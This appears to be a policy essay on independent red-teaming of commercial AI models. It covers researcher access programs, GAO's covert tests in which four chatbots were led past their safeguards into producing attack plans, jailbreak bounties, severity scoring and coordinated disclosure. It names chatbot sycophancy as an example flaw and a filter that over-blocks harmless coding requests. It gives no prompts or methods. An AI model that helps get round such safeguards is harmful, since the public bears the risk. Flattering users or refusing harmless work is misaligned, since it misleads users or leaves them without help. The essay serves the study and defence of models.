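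That review is about people who use models to test other systems, so it applies only indirectly to people who test the models themselves, though its main concern is relevant to both. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a suspicious request or suspend the person who made it, and under most of the bills it has no reason to check first whether the work was authorised. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which excludes authorised tests by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

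### How testers prove a legitimate purpose

Researchers have no general right to test commercial models, so they have to ask for an exception. CyberScoop describes two ways to get one at OpenAI. The company selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, which may take some members only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate access program that covers safety and misuse. Both routes are useful to the people accepted, but OpenAI decides whom to accept and, in the network, what they test.

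Longpre and colleagues heard in 2024 that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to improve an applicant's chances, and that some applicants to company programs never got an answer. The advantage of knowing someone was an impression among researchers and was not measured. A company could easily test it by publishing how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait.

Newer programs give verified people more help with sensitive subjects. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, individuals verify their identity and businesses can apply for a whole team. Anthropic has a verification program for security professionals. In biology, both companies have arrangements to relax some safeguards for vetted scientists and institutions.

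These programs are for people who want the model's help with defensive security or legitimate biology, rather than for people testing its safeguards. A verified user may get a version that refuses less, so a refusal rate measured on it would reveal little about how often the model refuses ordinary users. A tester who wants to study ordinary safeguards needs an ordinary account and a promise that the company won't close it. Longpre and colleagues proposed something closer to this.

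Makers of test sets also decide who may download their material. *JailbreakQR* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricts access to 400 jailbreaks and the answers they produced, which people can use to check automatic graders. Applicants must give an institutional email address or an ORCID, a number that identifies a researcher across publications, and accept an agreement that forbids commercial use and redistribution without permission. Rejected applicants can't apply again.

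| Check | What it shows | What it doesn't show | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID | The applicant has a registered research identifier | Training or purpose, since anyone can register free of charge | Very few people, if reviewers accept an empty profile |
| Institutional email | The applicant can use an address at a university or other organisation | What the applicant will do, or whether a supervisor knows | Independent researchers |
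| Use agreement | The applicant has accepted the rules | Whether the applicant will follow them | Company testers, where it bans commercial use |
| Identity check | Who the applicant is | Competence or purpose | People without accepted documents, or who need anonymity |
| Review of a proposal | A plausible plan | Whether the applicant will keep to it | People with little time, English or experience of applications |

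None of these checks can establish a person's intentions. First-year students have university addresses as well as professors, and a dishonest person may have one too. The checks are more useful for accountability, because a team that knows who received a file knows whom to ask first if it leaks. They also put off people who are merely curious. They may be enough for 400 jailbreaks from 2025, but they would be far too weak for a collection of correct answers about dangerous biology.

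*JailbreakQR* accepts an ORCID as an alternative to a university address, which makes it more open to independent researchers. Making rejections permanent is harder to defend, because an applicant who fills in the form badly, or who joins a university a year later, should be able to try again.

Reviewers could better assess people without an institution by looking at their work. An applicant could supply an earlier publication or responsible flaw report, a short plan, and the name of someone who will vouch for them. These take longer to review than an email address, but they are better evidence of purpose. Newcomers would still have trouble qualifying, so a team could start them on less sensitive items.

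### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking for permission. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests, which covered the four most used platforms in April 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

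That request gave the tests a public mandate, and GAO has to answer to Congress for how it does its work. But the request did not give GAO the companies' consent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests, and calls the project something of a departure from GAO's usual reviews of government functions.

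According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with testing in the spring. GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November.

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full report, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

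The investigators began with prompts from academic studies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the nonprofit MITRE, but these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then adapted their requests to each system's answers and used common techniques for getting past safeguards. All four platforms produced usable information in less than 12 hours. Testing with only a fixed set of published prompts would have revealed no problem with any of the four.

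To check the plans, GAO did research, visited suggested places and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander. It built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step. The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro mentions misplaced roads in one, and high walls in another that would have blocked the view of the targets. GAO still judged that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information.

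This is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but it can't show how often they do, because GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's main findings also concern whether the information was usable, which is different from uplift, since a person might have found some of it with a search engine.

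### What GAO withheld and how the companies replied

GAO did not publish the prompts, the techniques or the operational details of the plans. It labelled the platforms A to D without naming the companies. Withholding the details was clearly right. The safety case for concealing the names is weaker, though identifying the weakest platform could have shown an attacker where to start. GAO ran one test per platform and used two different scenarios, so publishing the names would also have encouraged readers to rank the companies, which the data could not support.

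The drawback is that outsiders have to trust GAO's judgment. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify them, according to Mascaro. An agency that runs such a test could by default give each developer the full record of its own platform's conversations, since a developer needs to see a failure to correct it.

All four companies said they had improved their systems since the spring. Their other replies varied:

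- **Anthropic** accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. FedScoop reports that it disputed the comparison between models.
- **Google** pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.
- **OpenAI** reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, by Brinsa's account.
- **SpaceXAI**, which makes Grok, said that the outputs came from paid accounts in the United States, for which it has separate moderation policies.

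OpenAI's count and GAO's finding can both be correct. Fewer than 1% of the responses broke the policy, yet the investigators got what they wanted from the conversation as a whole. Either those three responses contained most of the harm, or a series of acceptable responses added up to a usable plan. A test set that scores each response separately would miss the second kind of failure.

FedScoop, as Brinsa cites it, reports SpaceXAI's reply that it treats paid American accounts as lower risk than free or foreign ones. But payment doesn't show a user's purpose. GAO's investigators bought subscriptions to three of the services to get higher usage limits, and an attacker could do the same. Many honest researchers who are abroad or lack funding would be treated as higher risk.

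The platforms noticed some of this activity, and each one refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended and that two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, although GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate.

### Covert tests without a public mandate

Campaign groups also test chatbots under false identities. In an August 2025 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, described posing as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asking about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. To get a larger sample, it sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's programming interface and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds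 to sensitive situations.

The large sample is an advantage over GAO's single run per platform. But the programming interface may not have the same protections as the app that teenagers use. The group also decided for itself what counted as harmful, and it had a reason to want striking results. GAO has less of a stake in the outcome, though the senator who requested its report is using it to argue for legislation.

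The legal difference is larger. No legislature had asked the group for its test, so it could not cite a public mandate if OpenAI objected to the false ages. X, formerly Twitter, had already sued the group in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform, alleging breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A group with lawyers and donors can survive such a case, but a lone researcher might not be able to afford even the first few months.

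Covert testing is still sometimes justified, because a company that knows about a test can treat the tester's account differently. A newspaper or campaign group may be the only organization willing to check what a child would see. The case for it is strongest when an open test could not answer the question, the testers deceive only the company, and they stop as soon as they have confirmed the failure.

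An independent researcher should not copy GAO's scenarios. A company that sees what looks like preparation for an attack may contact the police, and GAO can explain itself to the police far more easily than a person working alone can. The researcher can instead test a downloaded model, after checking its licence, or use a company's research program. If they can't answer their research question either way, they can write to the company with a short description of the test, its dates and the account they will use, and keep the reply. If the company doesn't answer, they still don't have permission, but their letter is a dated record of what they intended to do.

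## Reporting results to AI developers

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak of its model. His report included screenshots of several harmful answers, one with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the episode. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several developers.

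The email went to the address that xAI was still giving for jailbreak reports in early 2026. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every report seriously. The company, now called SpaceXAI, may have read this one and fixed the problem without replying. But Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing that, and someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

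### What five companies accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete ways to report jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. The ones that pay for reports require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the findings confidential.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can report | Grading and reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | NDA |
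| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None, with rare exceptions | Anyone | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000, by an internal rubric | NDA, which still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber program | Those that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment; the draft severity scale is public | No NDA; publication once both sides agree on timing |
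| Anthropic, email | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated for jailbreaks |
| Google, feedback in the product | Single harmful answers | Any user | No reward | None stated |
| Meta | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a winner to get answers to five biosafety questions with one prompt. Its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

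The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers other faults, such as hidden text that reliably hijacks a user's agent. OpenAI may still consider a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. In November the company raised its rewards for software vulnerabilities to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Under the July terms, a universal biology jailbreak earns less than a third of that maximum.

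Members of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* get free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful biology questions to try to make it answer. They can tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. A chemical weapons finding like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI might therefore not qualify for either.

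Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such a finding, which slightly overstates the problem in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models but lists an email address for jailbreaks, and the rules for its infrastructure bounty, published in May, list another. Under the infrastructure rules, Anthropic also promises an acknowledgement within three business days, legal safe harbor and support for publication once both sides agree on timing. But those rules exclude jailbreaks too, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one gets any of this.

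Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty but encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason, which is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That is partly fair, since a model has no single faulty line of code to correct. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

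They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but neither tool has a place to describe the method or guarantees a response. Google's reason may justify not paying for jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why a researcher who finds a serious one can't send Google a proper description.

For Meta, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report only that its program explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

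### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks followed a dispute over a single report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

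The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, agreed that the report was not alarming. She called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defence, in a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes. She was not working for Anthropic, but the company had chosen to show her the report. Neither account includes the government's reasoning.

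Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This is fairly good evidence against Google's view that fixes take a long time, at least for a narrow jailbreak. However, the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The company argues that the episode showed the need for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. A draft scale that Anthropic published soon after the models returned, and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a cyber jailbreak on four points:

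- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total score determines the severity level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational. Reviewers can raise the final level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower it.

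Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably score zero as well. That score may be right, but the company that drafted the scale had just lost its main product for 19 days over that finding. When a developer has this much at stake, an outside reviewer should score the finding.

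### Why the cyber program is open and the biology program is closed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers in the cyber program sign no NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They think Anthropic opened the program because of government pressure, reasoning that biological weapons are no less serious than hacking. The timing supports their view, since Anthropic announced the program on the day the government lifted the controls.

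There are also reasons to treat software security and biology differently. A software owner can usually patch a vulnerability once it is known, but there is no comparable fix for a newly publicised way of causing disease. Anthropic also gives members of the biology program a set of harmful questions, which it has good reason to keep private.

But these reasons only justify keeping the questions, the answers and perhaps the methods secret. They don't justify a ban on saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic could also still accept biology jailbreaks from people who have never seen the questions, under the same terms as its cyber program.

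### Getting one report to every affected company

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models has to tell each company separately, and an NDA may prevent this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one bounty is then allowed to warn a second company.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a remedy in 2025. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise how it would work:

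1. The researcher fills in a standard flaw report. It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds tags that help set priorities.
2. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the researcher also reports how often the bad answer appears in response to relevant prompts.
3. The researcher sends the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center.
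4. The center passes it to everyone who may need to act, such as the model's developer, suppliers of training data and the sites that host the model.
5. The developer handles the report through a system that lets the researcher stay anonymous and follow progress. It also offers a safe harbor to researchers who kept to its rules.

The frequency figure is especially useful because a company sorting hundreds of reports needs to know whether a failure happens once in two attempts or once in a thousand, while a few screenshots show only that it happened.

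Longpre and Appel also want developers to pay for reports of safety flaws, not only security bugs. A few outside buyers already do, including 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards but up to $15,000 for extracting its weights.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026 by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities, turns part of the 2025 proposal into software. Researchers use it to submit flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center's existing process for software vulnerabilities, so no new institution is needed. The center also has decades of experience with embargoes that involve many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on whether AI companies choose to engage.

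They want a clearinghouse that would go further than forwarding reports. It would:

1. Accept jailbreaks all year round, after checking the submitter's identity.
2. Grade each one against a rubric that all the leading developers helped to write, with outside specialists to check dangerous answers.
3. Notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
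4. Help companies share fixes, for example by hosting data for training filters.
5. Pay and credit the finder after the embargo, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them.

The published figures may be the most valuable part, because outsiders may currently be unable to tell a company that fixes a jailbreak in two days from one that ignores it for a year.

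The proposal also has problems. A clearinghouse would be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for the most capable models. It would also depend financially on the companies it graded, since they would fund the rewards. Identity checks conflict with the anonymous reporting that Longpre and Appel want for researchers who fear losing their accounts. As a compromise, the clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports but require identification for payment or access to anyone else's findings.

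Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone prove negligence in court. They offer no direct evidence that this has happened, though legal scholars have warned about the incentive. An outside record of these reports would remove the advantage of ignoring them, but it would also give companies worried about lawsuits a reason not to take part.

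In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to narrow their NDAs, publish their grading rubrics, keep their programs open all year and share jailbreaks with each other. A company could make most of these changes on its own.

### Transluce's rules for its own findings

Testers can also adopt their own rules about whom to tell and when. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

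Transluce defines a **security vulnerability** as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could exploit to cause concrete harm soon, and that has a specific, feasible fix. This includes ordinary software bugs and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally disclose the vulnerability publicly within 60 days, unless the two sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

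A **behavioral flaw** is a bad pattern in how a model acts. Transluce's examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of such a flaw, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep useful information from consumers.

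Suppose a team following this policy finds a universal jailbreak on 1 March that gets detailed weapons advice from a commercial chatbot. The finding is clearly undesirable and dangerous, and the developer can probably train a filter against it. The team notifies the developer that day. It tests two rival chatbots, finds that the jailbreak works on one, and warns that company too. By 30 April the team would normally publish that the jailbreak existed, which systems it affected and whether the companies had fixed it. It would leave out the weapons advice and could withhold some of the attack wordings, for safety and to test the fix.

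Now suppose the same team finds that the chatbot praises nearly every business plan, including hopeless ones. There may be no quick fix, since the habit probably comes from training on users' approval. Criminals would gain little from the finding, and users could immediately start to distrust the chatbot's praise. The team would have no reason to wait 60 days before publishing, though it might send the developer a draft a week ahead to catch mistakes in the test.

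The division works well for these two cases but less well for a jailbreak of a model with downloadable weights. If there is no feasible way to fix copies already downloaded, the finding may not count as a security vulnerability. Transluce deals with this through an exception for information hazards, which specifically mentions downloadable models and allows Transluce to withhold details that would mainly help malicious users.

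Transluce lists four other exceptions:

- It can withhold some attack wordings so that it can later check whether a fix works.
- It can skip advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- It can follow a binding agreement, such as an NDA, that conflicts with the policy.
- It can remove sensitive personal information.

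The exception for uncooperative companies is risky. It puts pressure on a company that threatens researchers, but publishing a dangerous jailbreak without warning could harm people who had no say in the company's behaviour. The policy permits such publication but doesn't require it, and a tester should hardly ever publish a weapons jailbreak this way. The exception for binding agreements is understandable, but it means the 60-day limit may not apply when Transluce has privileged access, which is when it may learn the most.

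All these periods apply to flaws in a model. If a test has damaged someone else's computer system, the owner needs a warning immediately.

### Requirement 5.4 and the independence of testers

Transluce designed its policy to satisfy AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce says requirement 5.4 of the standard obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations.

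Developers and the public can hold the tester to this requirement. But Transluce's description includes no common deadline for evaluators, so two organisations might both comply while keeping similar findings private for very different periods.

Testers also want to limit developers' control over publication. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask AI companies to limit NDAs for evaluators who work inside them. They also ask companies to let these evaluators publish after a time-limited process for removing material that would endanger security, privacy or other critical interests. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, does not let developers remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio itself withholds material, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

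Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too weak on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes several objections:

- AEF-1 asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. The question misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.
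- The standard rules out organisational or financial control by the company under test but does not expressly rule out control by its competitor. It does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding.
- An evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back, and the standard has no remedy for this.

Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The example comes from METR's own list of disclosures, so METR apparently made the talks public even though that question didn't require it. Bak-Coleman also notes that a co-author of a Transluce report covering GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI.

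None of this shows that anyone changed a result. But conflicts of interest still matter because so much of disclosure is discretionary. Someone who hopes to work for a developer might agree to a longer embargo, or decide that an embarrassing finding needs more study. The forum could easily fix the first problem by asking about the past few years and any current job talks. The wish to be invited back is harder to address as long as developers choose who gets access.

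### How long to keep a jailbreak confidential

Developers have a reasonable case for long confidentiality. A fix takes time and may block honest users, and a published method can help attackers even after the fix. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documenting safeguards in detail could help people exploit them. The June withdrawal gives companies another reason for caution, since Anthropic lost 19 days of service over a finding it considered minor.

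Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that technology companies complain that large numbers of poorly researched, AI-written bug reports are making real vulnerabilities harder to identify. An application process keeps some such reports out. Happe and Cito found that papers describing a bypass often don't mention reporting it.

These arguments support an embargo, but only a temporary one. Permanent secrecy removes the pressure to fix a flaw quickly and keeps users and governments from comparing companies. A researcher at a rival company may spend months rediscovering the same weakness. Permanent NDAs also discourage some people from reporting to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, which gives the developer no time to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

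Keeping a jailbreak secret may protect a model less than companies hope. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, hiding or fixing one does little to stop a determined attacker, so researchers shouldn't assume that a model is safe when the embargo ends.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. The default is currently 90 days, and from January 2027 it will be 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic can grant extensions, and it normally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The biology program has no deadline. A biology jailbreak may deserve a longer one than a software flaw, because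 models are harder to patch than software.

The best compromise sets different rules for different parts of a finding. After 60 to 90 days, a tester can usually announce that a jailbreak existed, which company's model it affected, how serious it was and how long the fix took. The tester should publish the method only after the fix has held up, and in some cases should keep it private. Testers should never publish instructions for a weapon. These rules would give the public most of what it needs to judge a company while giving attackers very little help.

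Independent researchers should choose a reporting channel before they start, because signing an NDA may take away their right to publish or warn other companies. If they don't join a bounty, they can send the developer a short report with the date, the model version, the success rate and redacted evidence, and offer the full method through a secure channel. If nobody answers within about two weeks, they can try FLARE-AI or the CERT Coordination Center, which may have better contacts at the company. If that also fails, they can publish the dates of their messages and a general description of the problem, without the method.
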